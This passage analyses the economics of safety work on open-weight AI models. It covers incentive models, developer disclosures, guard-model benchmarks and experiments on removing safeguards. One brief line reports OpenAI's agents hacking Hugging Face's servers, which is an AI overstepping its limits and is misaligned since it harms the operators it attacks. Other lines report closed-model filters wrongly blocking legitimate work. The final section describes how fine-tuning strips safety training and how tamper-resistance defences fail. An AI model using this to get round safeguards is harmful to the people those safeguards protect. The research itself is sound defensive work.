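Here $c_i$ is the firm's own cost per unit, including accidents, and the sum adds up its rivals' costs. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how readily customers accept one firm's product in place of another's. Profit before any subscription fee is the market size times $q_i^2$. Rivals' costs have a plus sign, so a firm sells more when its rivals' costs are higher. If it gives them a fix that prevents accidents, their costs fall and so do its sales.

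In an example market of a million consumers, with $\gamma$ at 0.8, two firms each have costs of 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the most anyone would pay. Each earns about 81,600. One of them then finds a fix that lowers its cost to 0.18. If it keeps the fix to itself, its profit rises to about 88,600. If it gives the fix to its rival, its profit rises to only about 85,800, so sharing still leaves it better off than before but gives up two-fifths of the gain it would have made by keeping the fix.

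A travel agency that gives the same fix to a hospital loses no sales, because the two don't compete, but it gains nothing either. Even the small expense of documenting the fix and having a lawyer review it could therefore be enough to stop the agency from sharing it.

The same formula explains Tsoy's finding that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. When one firm has fewer accidents, part of its gain is sales taken from the others. With ten firms and $\gamma$ at 0.5, that share is three-quarters. If the firms set the industry's safety budget jointly, they would not count sales taken from each other as a benefit, and the industry's target would fall from 10 to 5.

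Halving safety would leave customers worse off, because costs would rise, raising prices and lowering output. If consumers' gains are counted along with profits, the best target is about 9.7, close to what competition produces. But competition doesn't always help, because as the number of rivals rises, each firm has less profit at stake and sets a lower target.

### When rivals share anyway

Rivals can still have a selfish reason to publish if they get something back. Henkel's model of two competing firms, which he built to explain embedded Linux, shows how this can happen. Each firm needs two technologies, and each cares more about a different one. The quality of firm A's product is

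$$Q_A = q_{A1} + a\,q_{A2} + q_{A1}q_{A2}$$

where $q_{A1}$ and $q_{A2}$ are the levels of the two technologies in its product, and $a$ is near 1 when the firms have similar needs and near 0 when they differ. The last term means that each technology is more useful when the other is good. A firm's profit is its own quality, minus $c$ times its rival's quality, minus its development costs, so $c$ measures the strength of competition. The firms first commit to publishing or to secrecy, and then decide what to develop.

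With $a$ and $c$ both at 0.2, a firm's profits are as follows.

| | Rival publishes | Rival keeps its work secret |
|---|---|---|
| Firm publishes | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Firm keeps its work secret | 0.576 | 0.18 |

A firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is publishing or keeping quiet. Mutual publication and mutual secrecy are both stable, but each firm earns more than three times as much when both publish. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm would do better by keeping quiet whatever its rival did.

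Secrecy hurts the firm that chooses it because of the last term in the quality formula. Suppose B withholds the technology it specialises in. A has to develop its own version and stops at 0.4, whereas B would have given it 0.8. This makes A's own speciality less useful to A, so A cuts its development there from 0.8 to 0.6. B was relying on A's speciality, so B's product gets worse.

If neither technology makes the other more valuable, this penalty disappears, and Henkel notes that the firms then no longer both choose to publish. For both to publish in the setting he considers realistic, competition must also be fairly weak and the firms' needs fairly different. He studied only two firms, and argued only informally that the result would hold with more.

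Safety fixes could meet these conditions. A bank may care most about leaks of personal data, and a clinic about dangerous medical advice. A customer may not trust a chatbot that handles only one of these problems well. But the firms must also be able to combine their work, which is easier with filters and tests than with retrained weights.

What each firm expects of the other also matters, because secrecy by both is stable too. Henkel thought it plausible that open-source culture had made the embedded Linux firms used to disclosure. Companies that came to AI through banking or insurance may not expect their competitors to publish anything, and in this model that is enough to keep them from publishing too.

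### Bargaining and safety floors

In Tsoy's game, the parties settle the fee after the provider has done its work. In *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), a developer and a specialist company first agree on how to split the revenue, then the developer builds a general model and the specialist adapts it. The paper concerns performance, not safety, but the incentives are similar.

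When each party's costs rise with the square of its effort, the developer invests in proportion to its share of the revenue. It invests nothing if its share is zero, much as zero bargaining power leads to no investment in Tsoy's game. The developer also has a reason not to take all the revenue, because the specialist works less hard for a smaller share. If the specialist can make improvements at half the developer's cost, a developer free to dictate terms would take two-thirds of the revenue and leave the rest to the specialist. Most standard ways of settling such a bargain lead to sharing even when one party's costs are far higher than the other's.

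An extension of the game includes many specialists, who either contribute improvements, sell the model as it is or stay out of the market. Selling it as it is counts as free riding here, although the specialist has paid for access by sharing revenue. A company can use openly released weights without paying anything.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a regulator to the same three researchers' earlier model. It finds that a weak minimum safety standard can make products less safe if it applies only to the specialist.

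To illustrate their formulas, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two parties split equally, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each party adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each party makes a profit of 3.

A regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.8. The product is already at 2, but the developer can now add nothing, knowing that the law will force the specialist to supply all 1.8. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, while the specialist's drops to 0.36, which is still better than leaving the market. In this example, any floor between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety, a floor below 1.5 changes nothing, and one slightly above 2 raises safety.

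The example holds the revenue split fixed, but in the full game the parties can bargain over it once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues report that the effect persists across a wide range of settings. It occurs only if the developer would have invested something in safety without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their numerical cases, with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three markets.

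Safety standards for both parties can leave everyone better off. In the simple example, suppose the regulator requires 1.2 from the developer and 2.4 from the finished product. Each party then adds 1.2 and earns 3.36, and safety rises to 2.4. Without the rule, each would add less, because it pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half the resulting revenue, and it has no assurance that the other will do its share.

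Tsoy found no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a cut by the developer makes the product less safe. Tsoy's firms aim for a total level of safety and make up for any cut, so a floor below their target has no effect. The timing of bargaining also matters. If Tsoy's provider leaves more work to its customers, they bargain for a lower fee, whereas the developer in the earlier paper has already secured its share by then.

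A very strict safety floor can still do harm in Tsoy's game, because firms may give up the technology or the provider may leave the market. Unless that happens, neither a standard for the firms' finished products nor a minimum for the provider's model lowers safety.

It is unclear which account fits open-weight models. A developer that earns nothing from the companies that deploy its model invests nothing extra in either game, so a safety floor for those companies could not make it do less. But if a developer makes its free model safer because it fears being blamed for what those companies do with it, a rule that shifts the blame to them might lead it to do less.

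Tsoy calculates that if a regulator moved part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider, everyone's investment and profit would stay the same, because the provider would charge higher fees. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise, so it would have to absorb the cost, release less or stop releasing weights.

### Rules that favour open release

Some laws and proposals give open models lighter obligations, which affects whether developers release weights at all. In Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, a developer chooses a degree of openness between 0 and 1. A regulator sets the threshold $\theta$ at which a model counts as open, and a developer below it pays a penalty $p$. Openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist, but it reduces what the developer can charge, and the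 developer gains only reputation in return.

The developer is indifferent between keeping its model closed and just meeting the threshold when

$$p = \theta\left(\delta + \frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1} - \epsilon - c_\omega\right)\alpha_1$$

The developer receives a share $\delta$ of the revenue from a closed model. The model's performance is $\alpha_0$ before the specialist adapts it and $\alpha_1$ afterwards. The reputational reward for openness is $\epsilon$, and $c_\omega$ is the cost of running the model, which an open developer passes on to users. A penalty below this amount doesn't lead the developer to open the model.

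The results depend largely on the model's initial quality. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the specialist, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase the revenue they share. The developer of a strong model can earn a good deal without outside improvements, so a rule that makes the developer open the model mostly transfers income to specialists. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, and both sides lose. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the developer withdraws the model.

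Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks, which they say a regulator would have to consider, but their results still bear on who pays for safety. In Tsoy's game, the provider spends on safety only because of the fee, and openness replaces the fee with reputation. The reputational reward in the openness paper depends on how well the model performs, not on how safe it is. A rule that promotes open release could therefore weaken the developer's incentive to do safety work, unless customers or governments think less of developers whose models cause harm.

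### What the models leave out

Tsoy covers frequent, relatively small errors that decline steadily as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. A firm can estimate what a few more rude or mistaken answers will cost it. It has much less reason to protect society from a disaster that would bankrupt the firm, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Harm to people outside the transaction also counts only if it affects the firm through fines or lost reputation. An appendix adds harm to the firm's own customers. Unexpectedly, adding this harm can lower the best level of safety spending. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and if some accidents are unavoidable, the extra sales bring extra accidents. The calculation still leaves out people who never bought the product, such as someone whose face appears in a fake image.

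In these games, no one can remove a safeguard. Tsoy's firms can only add to the provider's work, and Laufer and colleagues' specialist can't make the model less safe than it was when received. But with open weights, further training can undo safeguards, on purpose or by accident. If each firm's routine training in the ten-firm example destroyed half of the provider's contribution, the best level for the provider would drop from 25 to 6.25, and the lowest possible total cost would rise from 74 to 92.75. How well safeguards survive further training therefore affects who should do the safety work, as well as how much protection users get.

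The biggest omission from these economic models, when applied to open-weight AI models, is income from complements such as chips and hosting. The provider in Tsoy's model earns only access fees. The closest equivalent in any of them is reputation, which the openness paper includes.

If $\phi$ stands for the share of users' savings that reaches the developer by any route, Tsoy's formula gives a rough idea of what complements might change. With ten firms, the developer would have to capture more than a fifth of their savings for any extra safety work to pay for itself, while with forty firms, 5% would be enough. So a company that sells chips or hosting to the users of a very popular model could profit from making it safer even if it captured only a small share of each user's savings. The owner of a little-used model would need a much larger share.

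## What original developers report and release

In the economic models, a developer that earns nothing from the users of its AI model spends nothing extra on their safety. Outsiders can check at least part of that prediction because real developers publish technical reports and model cards with their releases, and several also publish separate safety tools.

### What the 2025 documentation covers

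Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten language model families. They ranked organisations by total downloads on the model hub Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, kept the top ten that had released a foundation model that year, and chose the most downloaded model from each. Where several sizes of a model shared one report, they counted the family once. Because the sample has one family per developer, it differs from a list of the ten most used models. It does not include Meta or Mistral.

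They looked for five kinds of technical safeguard that have a particular bearing on open weights.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related data curation | Removes or limits harmful training material | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that safeguards are hard to remove | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | Tests how dangerous the model becomes once someone alters it | 1 |
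| Staged deployment | Gives limited access before releasing the weights | 0 |
| Model provenance | Makes the model and its derivatives traceable | 0 |

The six developers differ in how much they report about data. IBM devotes a section to it in the documentation for Granite 3.3. OpenAI (gpt-oss), NVIDIA (Nemotron-Nano) and Microsoft (Phi-4) each give it a paragraph, while Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3) give it one to three sentences. Some of these passages cover later stages of training and include little about filtering before the main training run, the stage that may matter most for resisting tampering. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep and LLaDA-8B, from the research group GSAI-ML, mentions none of the five safeguards.

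Only OpenAI reports a tampering evaluation. Before releasing gpt-oss, the company retrained it the way an attacker might and described the results in a separate paper.

Casper and colleagues warn that developers may have taken safety measures they didn't report, and they did not judge whether the reported measures worked. They also left out ordinary refusal training, general safety tests and guard models, because these are not specific to open weights and some are easy to disable. DeepSeek may well have trained R1 to refuse dangerous requests. The review shows only that DeepSeek's report doesn't mention the measures that would still matter once others have the weights.

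They offer three explanations for the gaps: developers don't use these techniques, they use them without writing about it, or good techniques don't exist yet. The last seems right for tamper-resistant training, since fairly modest retraining has defeated even methods designed to resist it. It is less convincing for tampering evaluations, because OpenAI has done one and retraining a finished model is comparatively inexpensive. Giving a small group early access doesn't require new science either. For those two safeguards, developers probably skipped the work or saw no benefit in describing it.

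### Model cards and downloads

A larger survey suggests that users are not pushing developers to disclose more. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specific to safety, but only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

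The researchers searched the cards for safety-related words, using categories from the US standards agency NIST. Terms about information security appeared in 288 cards, terms about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and terms about harmful bias in 183. These counts overstate how many cards report safety testing, because a word search can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues complain that in many safety sections, developers warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't explain how anyone tested it or under what conditions it fails.

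The number of safety terms in a model card depended mostly on who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, and cards for Qwen models few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. In embedded Linux, customers got driver code by telephoning component makers. The most popular AI models don't have better safety documentation than the rest, which suggests that customers are not influencing model developers in a similar way.

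That evidence is suggestive at best. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, and a large customer might ask the developer questions privately. The paper also argues for reform, proposing a standard "safety card", so its authors had some reason to look for deficiencies. Still, such a weak relationship is hard to reconcile with strong public demand.

### Releases after October 2025

The review of the ten families quickly became dated. A timeline in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists three newer GLM models from Z.ai by August 2026.

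DeepSeek's documentation does not seem to have changed much. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces an open-weight model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. The paper's table of contents has detailed headings on the model's design, computing systems, training and test results, but none on safety. A passage on filtering could appear under another heading, such as the one on constructing the training data. But the introduction summarizes the model's performance on reasoning, agent tasks and images, describes the later training as standard practice with better data, and does not mention tampering.

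DeepSeek's R1 report mentioned none of the five safeguards, but the company has since changed its release policy. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it published a risk-management framework in December 2026 that sets conditions for future releases, including restrictions on opening the weights of its most capable models.

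Meta released Muse Spark Open with open weights but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

Withholding a model's weights is a developer's most reliable protection against tampering, but it does nothing for models that are already public. Withholding them also protects the developer's lead over competitors, and an outsider can't tell which reason led to the decision.

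These examples cover only two developers, but they suggest that developers are becoming more cautious about which models they release openly, while documentation of the released models has improved less, if at all.

### Guard models with fixed categories and with written policies

Developers have been much more willing to publish guard models. Meta introduced Llama Guard in 2023, and Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian followed in 2024. Alibaba published Qwen3Guard and OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025, and Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. NVIDIA has released several guard models, and the nonprofit ROOST distributes some. Casper and colleagues left guard models out of their counts but called them meaningful contributions.

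The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a classifier that learned a fixed list of nine harm categories during training. The categories include violence, self-harm, copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", which the team defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Qwen3Guard rates each text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team found controversial examples by training stricter and more lenient classifiers and applying the label wherever they disagreed. A company using the model can block controversial texts or let them through, but it has to accept Alibaba's categories or retrain the model.

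A policy-adaptive classifier takes the operator's own rules as input each time it judges a text, so two operators can get different answers about the same material. A fixed classifier would give both the same answer. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of material that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental health platform.

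Shieldstral takes three inputs. The first is an instruction that sets the context and how strict to be. The second is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the third is the text or image to judge. The model calculates one number for "yes" and one for "no", then turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

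If the number for "yes" is higher by 2, the score is about 0.88. Mistral counted scores above 0.5 as violations in its tests, but an operator who wants fewer false alarms can set a higher threshold.

The hard part of training Shieldstral is getting it to answer the operator's specific question rather than judge whether a text is generally nasty. Mistral had another language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one, then trained Shieldstral on questions about both rules. Before any safety training, the underlying model flagged nothing. After training on public datasets, it scored 61.1 out of 100 on a test with unfamiliar policies. Adding the rewritten examples raised the score to 84.4, and blending several versions of the model raised it to 88.7.

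These are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are violations with the share of violations that the model flags, so a classifier can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

### How the guard models compare

Mistral compared Shieldstral with ten other guard models. The table gives the results for those from model developers. The Shieldstral report shows some of the averages only as charts, but The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the numbers. The last column covers one category, physical harm, from a test Mistral built of whether a model can follow unfamiliar policies.

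| Guard model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Reads the operator's policy | Text safety, average F1 | Physical harm, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 | Yes | 84.9 | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 | Yes | 84.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 8 | No | 84.0 | 62.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | NVIDIA | 4 | Yes | 83.3 | 94.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | No | 69.1 | 55.1 |
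| ShieldGemma | Google | 9 | Yes | 54.7 | 87.4 |

The top four models score so closely on ordinary text safety that the differences probably don't matter to most operators. The fixed-category models score much lower on unfamiliar policies. On the full test of unfamiliar policies, OpenAI's model came first with 94.1, followed by NVIDIA's with 91.8 and Mistral's with 91.3. OpenAI's model reasons at length before it answers, as NVIDIA's did in this test, which takes more time and computing power than Shieldstral's one-word output.

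Mistral ran these tests, chose the benchmarks and wrote the policies for the last one. It did report a test that it lost, which is some reassurance. But a team's scoring choices can change how models rank. For example, Alibaba tested Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that blocks controversial texts and a lenient one that allows them, then counted the better score on each benchmark. Scored this way, the largest version averaged 90.0 on English prompts. Mistral averaged the two modes instead. Doing the same with Alibaba's figures gives about 86.3, slightly below the 87.0 Alibaba reports for PolyGuard, a competing model. Mistral's method seems fairer because an operator has to choose a mode in advance.

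Averages also hide weaknesses that would matter to particular companies, such as those with Indonesian customers. In Mistral's multilingual tests, Shieldstral scored 91.4 on English prompts and 55.5 on Indonesian ones, where OpenAI's model scored 78.5.

NVIDIA's comparison, unlike Mistral's, includes IBM's model. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report that their model averaged 0.85 on policies supplied by the operator, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, the next best, averaged 0.83. On standard tests of text prompts, they report that Qwen3Guard scored higher than their model, 0.89 to 0.85.

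### What the developers sell and what they publish

The first prediction from the open-source studies was that firms publish fixes that raise demand for their own products. NVIDIA sells the chips on which most of these models run. A guard model has to check every request, and often every answer, so each company that adopts one needs a little more computing. NVIDIA also gains when nervous firms decide that AI is safe enough to deploy. It publishes the weights, the training data and the process that generated its artificial examples, which is more than the other developers describe releasing. Singh and colleagues made permissive licences for both the model and the data a design requirement.

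Mistral sells custom training, computing capacity and access to its models. It offers the weights of Shieldstral under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the model runs on a single 16-gigabyte NVIDIA chip, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, released Qwen3Guard under Apache 2.0 in three sizes, along with a test dataset.

The prediction fits, but it could hardly have failed, because nearly every large technology company sells something that complements free AI models, and a similar explanation would work for almost anything it gave away. Meta fits least well. It earns its money mainly from advertising and gains only indirectly if another firm's chatbot behaves better. It does have a stake in hosting, since according to TechCentral.ie it has invested substantially in Nebius, one of the companies hosting Muse Spark Open.

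The gaps in what developers publish are a better test of whether commercial incentives drive their safety work. A guard model protects the company that deploys it from embarrassing or illegal answers. Tamper resistance mostly protects people who pay neither the developer nor the host but might suffer if an attacker stripped the safeguards from a copy. If commercial incentives drive the work, developers should release plenty of guard models and little work on tampering, and the documentation shows roughly that. The scientific difficulty of tamper resistance explains part of the difference, but not why only one model family in ten came with a tampering evaluation.

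False alarms give developers another commercial reason to improve guard models. The Decoder cites Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model whose filter sent 8% to 9% of tasks to a weaker model in Artificial Analysis's tests. One medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear". An adjustable filter is therefore worth having even for someone who cares only about keeping customers. NVIDIA's researchers measured false alarms, the kind of problem a paying customer asks about, and found that their model wrongly flagged harmless charts, forms and diagrams 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 4.

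The second prediction was that firms would withhold fixes that set their product apart. OpenAI is the clearest case. In ChatGPT, it uses classifiers to detect users' ages and a safety filter to route emotional requests to stricter models. By publishing gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gave companies that deploy models a tool for building the extra protections it had told some of them to add, but it did not release the system it runs in ChatGPT.

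It is hard to measure how much safety work developers withhold. If Alibaba or Mistral runs a better filter on its hosted service than the one it releases, it has no duty to disclose this. The published guard models do well on the available tests, so developers aren't just releasing their inferior work, but outsiders can't compare these models with any kept in-house. Developers also withhold material for reasons other than commercial advantage. NVIDIA held back some of its training and test data because of licensing and privacy restrictions. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that the data they did release could help attackers learn where a classifier draws its boundaries.

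The third prediction, that firms publish general fixes and keep tailored ones, is more accurate here than in embedded Linux. With policy-adaptive guard models, the developer publishes a general classifier that can follow many policies, and each operator writes its own rules in plain language. A bank can use Shieldstral with a policy drawn from years of customer complaints and keep the policy private. The bank also has less to contribute back, since it didn't have to retrain the model.

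Developers do build on one another's general work. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 from Google's Gemma 3 and used Alibaba's Qwen models to write examples of reasoning for it. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that one of NVIDIA's earlier models began as Meta's Llama 3.1, and another combined a Gemma model with reasoning from Qwen3. Of the 54.1 million examples that Mistral used to train Shieldstral, 45.2 million were text samples from open datasets. Mistral also used Alibaba's public test set and NVIDIA's Aegis tests in its evaluation.

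This is the closest that developers of open-weight models have come to the exchange Henkel found among embedded Linux firms. It works because other teams can easily use a dataset or a small classifier. But those helping each other are mostly large developers that were building guard models anyway.

### The reasons that developers give

Developers say they built their guard models to meet users' needs. The Qwen Team wanted to help operators with different safety standards, and to catch harmful text while a model is still writing it. Calvi and colleagues wanted to free operators from a fixed list of harms. NVIDIA's researchers also say they released their data to support transparent research on moderation.

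These public-spirited reasons need not be a cover for commercial ones. An engineer may want to protect users while the engineer's employer wants to sell chips, and both can favour the same release. The two motives lead to different decisions only where a fix would help the public without helping the company. OpenAI's tampering evaluation is the best example of public-spirited work, because it risked showing that gpt-oss was dangerous and no customer needed it to run a chatbot. OpenAI may still have gained from it, since a company that tests for the worst case can defend its decision to release the weights.

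Developers also have a political motive. In July 2026, companies including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA signed an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter had more than 70 signatories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but said that open models strengthen defenders and let people find and repair vulnerabilities. Hugging Face had earlier used open-weight models for defense when it investigated a hack of its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on advanced closed models mistook the investigation for an attack.

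After the letter, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance formed and promised to build and share open safety tools. Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August and mentioned in the announcement that it was an inaugural member of the group. Mistral must have begun work on the model well before the letter, so the campaign can't be why Shieldstral exists, but it may have influenced when and how Mistral presented the model. Companies that want governments to leave open weights alone have an interest in showing that open developers take safety seriously, and releasing a free guard model is an easier way to do so than building tamper resistance.

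The letter's argument about repair is weaker for models than for software, because repairing a model doesn't fix the copies already in use. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. His claim is too strong when a company runs a guard model to protect its own customers.

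### Heavy use and little revenue

Open models bring in little money for the amount of work they do, which limits what their developers can spend on safety. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and bring in about 4% of the money. He cites Mozilla's own *State of Open Source AI* report.

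If open models do a third of the work for 4% of the money, they earn about a twelfth as much as closed models for the same amount of work (0.04 ÷ 1/3 = 0.12, against 0.96 ÷ 2/3 = 1.44). Prices seem to account for most of this difference. According to a summary on the *Open source* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, a Hugging Face report from autumn 2026 gives output prices of $4.40 per million tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. The closed model's price is about eleven times higher, although one pair of prices can't represent the whole market.

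Both organisations have an interest in these numbers. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and signed the July letter, and Krikorian uses the gap to argue that closed companies are capturing value through the software they build around their models. Hugging Face distributes open models and benefits when they look cheap. Krikorian doesn't explain how Mozilla measured "work", or whether the 4% includes what hosts earn by running other companies' models. The exact ratio deserves little confidence. It is easier to believe that open models bring in much less per use, because anyone can host them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

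The original developer may receive only part of that small income. A customer who rents an open model from an independent host pays the host, which owes the developer nothing under a licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. A developer that depends on fees from its open models therefore has little money for safety work and little chance of earning it back. NVIDIA is in a different position because it can sell chips to the host whichever model the host runs.

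This may help to explain which companies publish guard models. Google, Meta, Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA all have large businesses apart from their open models, and OpenAI sells closed ones. Mistral, a much smaller company, depends more directly on selling AI. The 2025 review found four organisations whose documentation mentioned no safeguards, and none of them made any of the guard models that Mistral tested. But money can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four is LG's research arm, which is backed by a large industrial group.

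## What experiments show about whether a fix survives release

A developer that pays to make a model safer gets little for its money if the next user can undo the work. A company that deploys the model may also weaken the original safeguards through its own further training, and then have to pay to restore them. In the ten-firm example based on Tsoy's model, the provider's best level of investment fell by three-quarters when routine training destroyed half of its safety work. The one-half figure was an assumption, but researchers have measured actual losses by training models further and testing them again.

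### Harmless training

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained copies of each model on harmless data, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its own work, and on harmful data. They then gave each copy dangerous requests and scored its answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing.

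Harmless training raised the scores with little loss of general ability. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after harmful training. The 0.35 figure probably overstates what a typical company would see. Hossain and colleagues tried forty combinations of settings for each model and type of training. They reported the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. A company choosing settings for its own purposes would rarely choose the most harmful combination.

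The damage can also go unnoticed. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident and standard tests often missed it. Even if the developer's safety work was good, a careful company has to check the model's refusals after every round of its own training, and perhaps repeat the safety training. A guard model doesn't need this repeated work, because training the main model leaves it unchanged. That may be another reason developers publish guard models so readily.

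### Training meant to resist tampering

Many research teams have tried to train models to resist deliberate tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have found resistance to several hundred training steps at best. One step usually covers a small batch of examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it appears.

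Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, offer an explanation. They analysed fifteen defences and found that each one prepares the model for a limited attack. In one common type, the developer chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{c}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is high when the model answers harmful requests or does badly on ordinary ones. $\delta$ is a possible change to the model, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, so the first term measures the worst behaviour any of those changes could produce. $\mathcal{L}_{c}$ measures errors on ordinary tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. The developer must choose $\Delta$ before release, but an attacker decides afterwards how long to train and can eventually make a change outside $\Delta$,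 which the method doesn't protect against.

The researchers then tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. In all 72 runs, the model gave more harmful answers at the end of training than at release, and its score rose by an average of 0.372 on the scale that Hossain and colleagues used. At the highest rate, the six protected copies of Llama-3.1-8B ended training with scores within 0.013 of the unprotected copy's.

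One defence kept harmful answers low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Hossain and colleagues also found that defences could help against a weak attack, which used little training and data with only 2% harmful examples. After some adjustment, one defence cut the score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company whose training data happens to contain a few bad examples. But none of the seven defences the researchers applied held up against full-strength attacks while preserving the model's ability.

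Some defences also make the model worse in ways that customers would notice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.45 on the test of knowledge and reasoning without protection, but about 0.18 when protected by a method called TAR. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the protected model also got more questions wrong. TAR did lower the worst harmfulness score by 0.12.

Anyone with the weights and a moderate budget can apply this sort of training to a finished model, and university groups have done so. But when an outsider hardens a released model, attackers can still use the original, so the hardened copy helps only people who want a safe model. To hinder deliberate misuse, the original developer has to apply the training before the first release.

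### Leaving hazardous material out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to prevent models from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full set of training documents and others on a version without documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons.

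The filter first searched each document for words from a list, and more than 90% of documents passed this stage. One version of the filter removed all the rest, while another used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. They first had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right. On the repaired test, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted further training on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

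Further training on harmless data quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it made no difference to the filtered models. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own work therefore has no safeguard to restore, at least for this kind of knowledge.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous material supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models again answered well. A model connected to a search engine might find such a passage itself. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the supplied material, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. The researchers add that a person who can find the passage by searching may gain little from the model.

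Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without toxic text was not consistently harder to tamper with than an unfiltered one. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts because only a small share of the training documents contain them, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or obey a harmful request. Filtering would probably have done little about the flattery in GPT-4o.

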